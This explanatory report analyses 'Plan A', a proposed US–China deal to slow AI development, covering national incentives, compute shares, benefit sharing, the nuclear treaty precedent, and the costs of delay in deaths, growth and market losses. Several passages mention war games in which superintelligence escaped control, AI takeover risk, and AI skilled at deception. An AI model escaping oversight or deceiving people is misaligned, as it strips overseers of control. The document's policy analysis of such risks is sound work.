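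1a3orn is less sure that either change will happen. The United States may be eight months ahead in AI models, but China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else. Chinese leaders would want the deal for Alexander's reason only if they came to believe in time that the American lead would last and that AI would advance fast enough to make eight months decisive. 1a3orn thinks a "rising and confident power" would need a remarkable change of mind to accept such an invasive deal.

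In the invented example, a follower that puts the risk of the race at 30% would refuse the deal only if it thought it had more than about a 71% chance of winning. If it considered the race no riskier than the deal, that threshold would be 50%. Evidence that AI is dangerous could therefore persuade China to join even if it remained fairly confident of winning.

One of Plan A's authors agrees that the case for China joining is much weaker if China catches up, but replies that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal. That reply assumes at least one government knows it is behind. If both were 80% confident of winning, the country that was behind would score about 59 by racing and 54 under the deal, so it would refuse.

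Even if China were willing to join a slowdown, it might be unable to prove its good faith. Kokotajlo worries that chip smuggling could leave the Chinese government unable to account for the country's chips, which would lead American officials to suspect a secret project. He favors either enforcing the export controls properly or repealing them.

China could also sign a deal and cheat. The AI Futures Project gives a secret project in its scenario less than a 10% chance of winning and concludes that it wouldn't be worth attempting. One reader objected that slowing America could be a goal in itself, so China might gain from signing even if its secret project failed. The objection is strongest if China values American losses more than its own gains. Otherwise, cheating would endanger a deal that was making China much richer, in return for a small chance of winning.

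### What the United States would give up

The United States would give up its lead in algorithms, because total research transparency would let China read American companies' methods. Kokotajlo calls this a serious concession. In return, the United States would keep an advantage in compute under the scenario. The figures below come from Davidson's Forethought essay, except for the last column, which applies his estimate that the world's compute would grow about 10,000-fold in the 2030s.

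| | Share of compute before the deal | Share in 2040 | Approximate growth in its own compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 80% | 35% | 4,400-fold |
| China | 8% | 20% | 25,000-fold |
| Other countries | 12% | 45% | 37,500-fold |

The United States would still lead China, but by a far smaller margin. How much this matters depends on how a country uses its compute. A country that wants to cure diseases benefits from having thousands of times as much compute as before, but in a conflict it would care more about how much its rival had.

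The American lead might also shrink without a deal. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. It calls the lead fragile, because power grids, permits and political opposition are limiting construction there while China and the Gulf states try to attract or build more.

Davidson is more worried about what would happen if the deal failed. If nobody destroyed the new data centres, China would enter the next race with far more compute and with algorithms as good as America's. Even if both countries destroyed them, China would keep the algorithms and probably much better chip technology. He thinks China's industrial strength could then let it dominate, perhaps under a single global dictator.

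His worry could change the leader's decision in the example. Suppose the deal has an even chance of failing, close to Plan A's estimate, and a new race is as risky as the old one. If the leader's chance of winning had fallen from 80% to 50%, the new race would be worth 42 to it. The deal would then be worth 52.5, the average of 63 and 42, and the leader would prefer to race now, which is worth 59. If the deal preserved the leader's 80% chance, signing would be worth about 61, slightly more than racing now.

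Davidson still thinks Plan A would reduce the risk of an AI takeover much more than it would raise the risk of Chinese domination. He would like a version that better preserves the present balance, but each change in America's favour makes the plan less attractive to China.

Kokotajlo gives Americans who doubt that misaligned AI is dangerous two other reasons to sign a deal. A race could provoke a war with countries that feared American domination. It could also end American democracy, if a president and a chief executive fought over who commanded the superintelligence. He admits that such a president or chief executive is the hardest to persuade, since either might hope to win. Of the two governments, he thinks the American one is probably less likely to want a deal, because it is ahead.

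Leaders may accept a radical deal only when it is too late to help them. Kokotajlo's team has run about 100 war games in which players representing the United States and China often agreed to shut AI down, but usually after a superintelligence had already escaped control. The games are weak evidence of how real governments would act.

### A dividend for American voters

Plan A would give ordinary Americans a direct financial stake in the deal through a citizen's dividend. In the scenario, the payment begins in 2033 at $25,000 per person per year and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. Only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, so most people need the money. The amounts depend on the scenario's forecasts of extraordinary growth.

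The dividend rises with compute production. If the deal collapsed and the two countries destroyed their new data centres, voters could lose most of their income. A president who wanted to leave would have to explain this to them, which should make the deal more stable in the late 2030s. But the payments start about four years after the governments sign, so they can't win much early support unless voters already believe the forecasts.

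### What companies would lose and keep

Under Plan A, the leading AI companies would lose any hope of a monopoly and the secrecy of their research. *AI 2040* predicts that they would strongly oppose the plan. They could lobby against it until their government signed, but after that the law would require them to comply.

Companies could keep selling AI during a slowdown, and a limit on research might give them more computing capacity to sell. Kokotajlo suggests that the United States could begin by requiring frontier companies to use 80% of their compute for customers and 20% for research and training. He estimates that research and training now take about half. The rule would therefore give customers about 60% more capacity from the same chips, though prices would probably fall. He guesses that AI progress would slow by 25% to 50%.

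Governments could also pay companies for the research they publish, but this is expensive when companies are confident about their chances of winning. Suppose four equal companies are competing for a prize worth $400 billion, and each would earn $80 billion under a deal. Each has a 25% chance of winning, worth $100 billion, so a payment of just over $20 billion should persuade it to join. But if every company believed it had a 50% chance, each would want $120 billion, for a total of $480 billion, which is more than the prize.

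Companies might join a slowdown to avoid a government takeover. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement asks why an American government worried about superintelligence wouldn't take over the companies, which the reader thinks would be popular. A chief executive who expected this might prefer a deal that left the company private. But the reader also doubts that governments would leave such powerful AI in private hands. If companies share that doubt, they might not believe a promise that they could keep selling it.

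Companies might disagree about a slowdown. Those that are behind would receive the leaders' research for free. Chip makers would sell the chips for the fivefold annual growth in compute that the scenario expects in the early 2030s, whereas a full stop would take away much of their business.

### Sharing the benefits with other countries

Alexander sees including other countries as a nice gesture, because few of them could do much with AI on their own. Kokotajlo considers them more important, because some of them control parts of the chip supply chain and more of them will be able to build frontier AI as research spreads. He would therefore consult them from the start.

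Benefit sharing means deliberately helping other countries gain from AI. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) distinguishes between sharing the resources used to build AI, sharing access to finished systems, and sharing the money AI earns. Within these categories, Plan A's negotiators could offer four main things.

| Benefit | How easily the provider could withdraw it | Risk of spreading dangerous capability |
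|---|---|---|
| Access to models over the internet | Almost immediately | Low, if the provider monitors use and refuses dangerous requests |
| Data centres on national territory | The building stays, but the provider might disable the chips remotely | Moderate, because the host might seize the chips |
| A share of revenue | The provider can stop future payments but can't recover old ones | Low |
| Technology transfer, such as training methods or model weights | It can't withdraw what others have learned or copied | High for weights, lower for staff training |

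Data centres would matter most to the countries that host them. Kokotajlo suggests that Mongolia, which has no AI industry, might ask for money, inspection rights and even ownership of some of the machines in exchange for hosting them. It would also accept the risk of China seizing the data centres. If Canada refused to host the Chinese data centres, Kokotajlo would look for another country.

Money might be the simplest benefit to share, and in Plan A's imagined economy it would soon be plentiful. If the United States gave a tenth of its 350 million citizens' dividends to the 8.5 billion people elsewhere, each of them would get about $100 a year at the 2033 rate and about $6,600 at the 2035 rate. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes AI development funds run through the United Nations, the World Bank and regional development banks, which could distribute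 such payments.

A benefit persuades a country to join only if the country couldn't get it by staying out. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, contrast deliberate sharing with the passive spread of technology through markets. Markets had already made ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude available in most countries by January 2025. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) argues that ordinary sales may sometimes be enough if high prices don't exclude people, but also recommends more investment in the infrastructure that poorer countries need to run AI.

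Members could make staying out of the agreement more costly. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a scheme in which certified states restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. If both the United States and China took part, other countries would have a strong incentive to sign.

A trade ban on countries that don't join conflicts with the moral case for sharing AI's benefits. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, warn that billions of people may miss out on those benefits as things stand. Most of them had no part in the race, and a ban would punish them for their governments' choices. Dennis and colleagues also warn that powerful states could use benefits to force weaker ones to adopt policies against their own interests. Members could reduce the conflict by selling medical and educational AI to everyone and reserving data centres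 and revenue for countries that accept inspections.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that an agreement could include sharing the benefits of AI. A complete halt to AI development would leave fewer benefits to share, but the paper predicts that AI would still bring some even if its capabilities stopped advancing.

### The nuclear precedent

The best-known agreement to trade technology for restraint is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections of their nuclear materials. In return, the treaty's members recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology and promised to help them with it. The five recognised nuclear powers also promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

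Nearly every country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and most have kept their promise. But India and Pakistan stayed out and built nuclear weapons, as Israel is widely believed to have done. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon three years later. The five nuclear powers in the treaty still have their arsenals. It is hard to know how much the offer of peaceful nuclear technology contributed, since many members relied on an ally's nuclear protection or had little wish for a bomb.

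Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo thinks the nuclear treaty resembles Plan A because the leading country restrains itself to get a deal. He thinks the leading country has more reason to do so with AI, because AI is more likely than a nuclear arsenal to turn on its owner, and a president could more easily use it to become dictator at home. Plan A would also treat its two main members, the United States and China, more equally than the nuclear treaty treated countries with and without weapons, because both would accept the same ceiling.

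*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests how countries could share AI without sharing the means to build it. A group of allies led by the United States would train a frontier model on a jointly owned cluster. People in member countries could use the model over the internet, or licensed local companies could adapt it and sell access there. These companies would give each country some control over the service, but the service would still depend on a model held elsewhere.

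### Whether anyone could trust a promise of access

A country that comes to depend on foreign AI in its hospitals and tax offices gives the provider great power over it. Dennis and colleagues point out that suddenly losing access could leave such a country more vulnerable than if it had never had it, because it might have neglected its own alternatives. As of January 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic excluded several countries from their services, including China, Russia and Iran.

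Governments can cut off access to AI models too. Kokotajlo is encouraged that the Trump administration, after long opposing AI regulation, quickly used export controls to stop the deployment of a Claude model it feared people could jailbreak. A foreign government might instead conclude that relying on American AI is risky.

In an older example, the United States agreed in 1963 to supply nuclear fuel to India's Tarapur power station for thirty years. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Congress tightened the conditions for nuclear exports. France took over the supply in the early 1980s, which allowed India to keep the station running.

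Having several suppliers of AI models may protect a country better than a promise from one. Plan A would help because companies in several countries would sell models of similar capability. This protection would fail if the United States and China agreed to cut a country off, which they might do to punish cheating.

Members could also set up a reserve of data centres under international management, with enough capacity to keep essential services running. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps a similar reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for countries that lose their normal supply for reasons outside their control. Governments could also pay several years of promised revenue into an independent fund in advance, so that if they broke the promise, the recipient would lose only later payments.

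The guarantee doesn't have to be perfect. In the first example, a country without frontier AI scored 36 inside the deal and 18 outside. If losing access would reduce its score to 9, it would still gain on average by joining as long as it thought the chance of being cut off was below two in three. A cautious government might want the risk to be much lower, especially if its hospitals depended on the service.

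*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* raises the question of what a country could do if a party that broke the agreement had sole control of AI development. While several countries are at the same ceiling, they can threaten to withhold chips, trade or their own AI from a country that breaks the agreement. If one country reached superintelligence alone, it might no longer care about those threats or its earlier promises.

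### Whether sharing would spread the danger

The most reliable way to guarantee a country access is to give it its own copy of the model, but then nobody can take the copy back from a reckless government or a thief. This is one reason Plan A shares access but keeps model weights secured. Kokotajlo would also invest heavily in defences against terrorists who use AI, and admits this is one of his less satisfying answers.

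Countries can misuse equipment that others share with them. India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Similarly, a host country might seize a data centre provided for medical research and use the chips to train a forbidden model. Remote controls would make this harder, but they would also make it easier for the provider to cut off a host that had done nothing wrong.

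Some technology is safer to share. Dennis and colleagues suggest sharing AI that defends computer networks or detects new diseases, since an attack or outbreak in one country can spread to others. They note that the United States already shares data on objects in space with other governments, including China's, to prevent satellite collisions.

Sharing technology can also encourage a country to race. Dennis and colleagues cite models in which it narrows the gap between leader and follower, so that a country that would have stayed out thinks it can win. If racing costs 20 and winning is worth 100, a country with a 10% chance of winning would lose 10 on average, so it wouldn't race. If shared technology raised its chance to 30%, it would gain 10 on average. A payment of 15 that ended if it began to race would make staying out the better choice again.

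## What several years of delay would cost

Delaying advanced AI would have four main drawbacks. Some people would die of illnesses AI might have cured, and most people would have lower incomes than they could have had. Investors would lose money. The world would also be exposed for longer to dangers such as war and pandemics, which a safe superintelligence might reduce.

### Deaths during the delay

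About 170,000 people die every day, according to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). That is 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. Over a ten-year delay, about 7.5% of people now alive would die. If superintelligence would either kill everyone or soon end most deaths, the delay would have to cut the risk of catastrophe by about 7.5 percentage points to save as many people as died during it.

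The break-even figure is lower if the starting risk is high, because some of those who died during the delay would have died in the catastrophe anyway. With a starting risk of 25%, a ten-year delay has to reduce the risk by about 6 percentage points, and with a starting risk of 50%, by about 4. Greenblatt's estimates of the risk under Plan D and Plan A differ by 38 points, which is several times the reduction needed to justify a ten-year delay. But someone who puts the risk at 5% shouldn't wait more than about seven years, even if waiting would remove the risk completely.

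This calculation assumes that medicine would improve quickly, but slower progress would hardly change the break-even figure. If new treatments took 15 years to reach everyone, a ten-year delay would still make each one arrive ten years later. The figure would fall if AI could prevent only some deaths. If it prevented half of them, the delay would have to cut the risk by only about 4 points.

Delay would do even less harm if AI cured diseases without reversing ageing. Most people who die in a given year are old, and a cure might give each of them ten more years, whereas a catastrophe would take about 40 years from the average person. A ten-year delay would then save as many years of life as it lost if it cut the risk of catastrophe by about 2 percentage points.

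The calculation also assumes that nobody benefits from better AI during the delay. Under Plan A, people would use increasingly capable systems throughout the 2030s, and Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* promises a cure for cancer by 2035. Cancer causes about one death in six worldwide, so curing it halfway through the delay would lower the break-even figure from 7.5 points to about 6.9. If AI halved all deaths from 2035, the figure would be about 5.6. Bostrom doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would reduce deaths this quickly, because new treatments must go through long clinical trials and then reach billions of people.

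A full halt would give up more of these benefits, though MIRI's draft treaty allows exceptions for medicine. At the present death rate, about a fifth of the people now alive would die during a 30-year halt. The true share would be higher because their death rate would rise as they aged.

### Bostrom's case for a short delay

Kokotajlo compares even Plan A to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks a better comparison is risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness. A heart patient might wait for a better surgeon, but could die while waiting.

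Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. The model leaves out people's dislike of gambling with their lives and everyone not yet born, so Bostrom does not call either risk acceptable.

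The choice between launching now and launching later is more relevant to a slowdown. In Bostrom's model, waiting another year is worthwhile as long as that year of research lowers the risk by more than the annual death rate multiplied by the chance that a launch would go well. The best length of delay therefore depends heavily on the death rate.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* assumes a constant death rate of one in 40, or 2.5% a year, to match the 40 years that people have left on average. The real rate today is less than a third of that, because people now alive are fairly young on average and most of their deaths are decades away. The last column of the table uses 0.75% in the same formula.

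| Starting risk | Share of the remaining risk that research removes each year | Best delay at 2.5% deaths a year (Bostrom) | Best delay at 0.75% deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | About 11 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9 years | About 20 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 5.7 years |

The 20-year figure is too long, because today's population would be dying faster by then. But the 20% row shows that an assumption about the death rate can determine whether the delay lasts months or about as long as Plan A's.

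Bostrom also considers people who value each future year 3% less than the one before. With a 20% risk and slow research, the best delay then rises from 8 months to 2.6 years, because these people care less about living for centuries. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, the best choice in the model is to launch at once.

In a more realistic version, safety research is fastest just after developers have built the system, because they can then study it directly. Bostrom supposes that the risk falls by 70% a year for the first three or four months and 25% a year for the next twelve, then much more slowly. If such a system is five years away and the starting risk is 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years, about as long as the faster progress lasts. Bostrom therefore favors building the system quickly and being ready to slow down before deploying it fully.

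This supports saving most of the delay for when AI is very capable, as Plan A does by holding at expert level. But Plan A's hold lasts about five years. The model supports a pause of that length if AI has already made death rare, because people then have little to fear from illness while they wait. In one version, where the death rate falls to that of a healthy young adult as soon as the system exists, the best pause rises from 1.3 years to 6.3.

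The best timing also depends on a person's age and health. An 85-year-old with heart disease might accept a large risk for a chance of a cure next year, while a healthy 20-year-old could wait 20 years at little personal risk. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would favour an earlier launch, because the old and the sick have less to lose and can't wait for the risk to fall.

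In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for speeding up AI and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A commenter on Bostrom's paper expects people to quote its calculation as a reason to hurry, although it leaves out most of the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he wasn't claiming it was right to count only people now alive, but that he considers that perspective one part of a more plausible view.

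### People not yet born

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) reaches a very different conclusion because it counts future people. If humanity could settle other galaxies, every year of delay would prevent an enormous number of lives. But those galaxies will last for billions of years, so even a long delay would prevent only a tiny fraction of the possible future lives, whereas extinction would prevent all of them. He calculates that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

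On this view, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction even slightly. The 7.5% of people who would die during the delay still matter, but they are very few compared with everyone who might live later. Someone who gives future people only a little weight would still accept the delay for a cut in risk much smaller than 7.5 percentage points, provided they expect the future to be very large and good.

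The argument applies only to a delay that eventually ends. Bostrom warns in a 2026 paper that a temporary pause could become a permanent ban, either openly or through repeated extensions. Assuming the starting risk is low enough to ignore, a ten-year delay with a 10% chance of becoming permanent would have to reduce risk by nearly 17 percentage points for people now alive to break even. A permanent ban would also deprive future people of whatever superintelligence could have made possible.

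### War, pandemics and other dangers

A disaster that killed many people during the delay would affect the calculation differently from one that caused extinction. The World Health Organization estimates that Covid-19 caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, or 0.2% of the world's population. One such pandemic during a ten-year delay would raise the break-even figure from 7.5 to 7.7 points. A nuclear war that killed a tenth of the world's population would add about 10 points, but a 5% chance of such a war during the delay would add only half a point on average.

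For people who care mainly about future generations, extinction matters far more than deaths from disease. Bostrom describes a simple model by Binder (2021), in which it is best to launch once safety research no longer improves the odds faster than other dangers worsen them. Suppose the chance of a safe launch is 80%, and other dangers have a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year. Waiting another year is worthwhile if research raises the chance of a safe launch by more than 0.08 percentage points. If the yearly risk were 1%, research would have to raise it by more than 0.8 points.

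Nobody has reliable figures for these risks, and they might rise during a slowdown. Bostrom thinks AI just short of superintelligence could make biological weapons easier to build, produce swarms of autonomous drones or raise international tensions enough to start a war. In his model, if the death rate doubles once such systems appear, the best pause is only modestly shorter. In one case with a starting risk of 80%, it falls from 2.2 years to 1.3.

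Faster economic growth might also make the world safer. Bostrom cites a 2020 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which humanity is rich enough to build weapons that could destroy it but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth would shorten that dangerous period, even if it raised the risk in the short run. A slowdown that kept people poor could therefore also make them less safe.

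### Growth under Plan A

Plan A predicts a prosperous decade. 80,000 Hours reports that in the scenario the economy is growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33, fast enough to double in less than 14 months. Kokotajlo told Semafor that "we're not exactly de-growthers". Alexander argues that the economy would still grow faster under Plan A than many technology enthusiasts expect it to with unrestricted AI.

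The supply of workers limits economic growth today. If a company doubles its machines but can't hire more workers, its output rises by much less than double. Once AI and robots can do all the work, adding machines also adds workers, so twice as many machines can produce roughly twice as much. Robots can build factories that make more robots. If machines made enough in a year to replace those that wore out and double their number, the economy would double every year.

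Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed economic models of AI, call this capital that can "self-replicate". They say capital can also "self-improve" if AI does research as well. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) estimates how fast an economy could grow with present production methods if labour were free, so that only physical limits remained.

*GATE* (2025), a model from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines these ideas. More compute produces better AI, which automates more jobs and raises output. People can then invest the extra output in more compute. The model slows this loop by making very rapid investment expensive.

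Romeo Dean did most of Plan A's compute and economic modelling, according to TIMEWELL's *AI 2040 forecast explained* (2026). Growth under Plan A would be faster still if the countries didn't limit it with permits. The slowdown therefore holds back the most capable AI much more than the use of existing AI.

### Doubts about the projections

Growth of 85% is far above most forecasts. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* collects predictions from people close to the AI industry, and Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) lists economists' estimates.

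| Who | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Sholto Douglas, Anthropic researcher | Economies doubling yearly in the 2030s |
| Plan A scenario | About 85% a year by 2032–33 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 30% a year or more, possibly within a decade |
| Dario Amodei | 10–15% a year |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2023) | 2.8 points above normal growth |
| Goldman Sachs (2023) | 1.5 points above normal growth |

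Economists doubt that AI will transform economic growth, even if it advances very quickly. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* describes a survey in which their median forecast for growth in 2050 was 3.5% a year, assuming that AI outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, some economists point out that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth, and that power plants, chips and data centres take time to build.

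The surveyed economists may be relying too much on the past, since no earlier technology could replace nearly all human labour. But the models that predict explosive growth have problems too. Epoch AI's *AI and Explosive Growth Redux* reports that, according to *GATE*, the best level of AI investment for 2025 would have been $25 trillion, about a fifth of world output. Epoch AI found this puzzling, but still came to think explosive growth was possible in more cases than it had expected.

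A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asks who could afford to buy so much output. Plan A's dividend would give people money to spend, but the dividend itself depends on the growth. One reviewer who broadly supports Plan A guesses that growth would be 30% to 60% a year under weaker restrictions than Plan A proposes.

### If growth is ordinary

The income lost through a delay depends on how fast the economy would have grown without it. Suppose a complete halt to AI leaves growth at 2% a year for ten years.

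| Yearly growth without the halt | Income after ten years, compared with income under the halt |
|---|---|
| 3.5% | 16% higher |
| 10% | About twice as high |
| 30% | About 11 times as high |

With ordinary growth, even a complete halt would cost less income than many countries gain in a decade, and a slowdown that let people keep using existing AI would cost less than a halt. But with ordinary growth, Plan A couldn't promise quick abundance to make up for the delay.

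If economic growth stays ordinary, AI may be too weak to be dangerous, and a long delay would achieve little. But growth could also stay ordinary because regulation or shortages of power and factories hold back the economy, even as AI becomes very good at hacking or deception. In that case, a delay would sacrifice little growth and still be useful.

RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* gives an idea of what limiting autonomous AI would cost by comparing a world of AI agents that work by themselves with one where AI remains a tool for people. The agents raise growth by a median of 2.6 percentage points a year, which would make the economy about 1.7 times as large after 20 years as it would be without them. RAND's own figure for 2045 is 3.6 times, and the gap is enormous in some of its simulations.

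*AI risks are not fundamentally unique* argues that the cost of delay will rise as AI comes to produce most economic growth, and compares pausing AI today to pausing electricity in 1880. One reader replied that even if AI stopped becoming more intelligent in 2027, growth would still rise well above 5% a year as people adapted it to robots and other uses. This reply applies better to Plan A than to a full stop, because Plan A encourages people to build those robots.

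### How much risk is growth worth?

The economist Charles Jones models the choice between growth and survival in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). He assumes that AI raises growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance of causing extinction in each year that people use it. In his model, society can stop using AI at any time and keep the income it has gained. He also assumes that a year of life is worth about six times what a person consumes in a year.

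How long society should use AI depends on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to people's wellbeing, society should use AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction in exchange for a roughly 55-fold rise in income. If extra income loses value somewhat faster, society should stop after four or five years, at a total extinction risk of about 4%.

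The risk in this model doesn't fall while people wait, so the model can't be used to work out how long a safety pause should last. But it implies that higher income alone gives people who are already comfortable only a weak reason to hurry, and gives the poor a stronger one. As Bostrom notes, Jones finds that people should accept much more risk if AI also helps them live longer, because additional years of life don't lose value the way additional purchases do.

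Jones reached a related conclusion in earlier work from 2016. As people get richer, they value another year of life more relative to additional goods, so it can make sense for a society to slow growth for safety. Both models therefore suggest that deaths during a delay deserve more weight than lost income.

### What investors would lose

Investors would feel the cost of a slowdown first. In *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (Bayesian Investor, 2026), Peter McCluskey estimates that a two-year international pause beginning in 2028 would immediately lower the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, by 27.8%, a loss of about $20 trillion. He expects the index to still be down 17.6% a year later.

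| Part of the market | Immediate fall | Fall after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Leading AI developers | 69% | 64% |
| Chip makers | 56% | 50% |
| AI applications | 44% | 34% |
| Large cloud companies | 34% | 24% |
| Companies outside AI | 12% | 1% |

These figures come from one investor's model, and he calls some of its assumptions "fairly arbitrary". He assumes that the pause cuts spending on AI training by 90%, and that markets would otherwise expect economic growth to rise to 30% a year by 2040. When he varies how important AI is to the economy and how much AI's value depends on new training, the immediate fall ranges from 19% to 36%. The implied loss in the AI sector's value is $840 trillion, more than 11 times the value of the entire index, which is a good reason to be cautious about the model's precise results.

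The length of the pause has little effect on the market's fall, which is 27.5% for a one-year pause and 29.6% for a four-year one. Most of the revenue is lost after the pause, when McCluskey expects regulation to halve the rate of progress. By 2040, AI companies would earn $26 trillion a year instead of $201 trillion. A government could therefore limit the damage more by making a convincing promise about later regulation than by shortening the pause.

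Markets might fall differently under Plan A, because it begins by halting training and moves new data centres to places where a rival can destroy them. One forum commenter guesses, without modelling it, that the crash would be 30% to 50% as large as if governments dismantled the whole AI chip industry. Another, also guessing, replied that investors would see a good chance of progress soon resuming.

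A fall in share prices isn't the same as a loss to the economy. A commenter on *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* points out that money leaving AI companies would move to the next-best investments. Share prices also reflect the future profits investors expect, so adding the market loss to the lost income would count part of the cost twice.

The market loss could still determine whether a slowdown lasts, because it would come long before most of the benefits. McCluskey expects the loss to create moderate political pressure to weaken the pause. He also expects voters worried about their jobs to push for a strong pause, and he doesn't try to predict which side would win.
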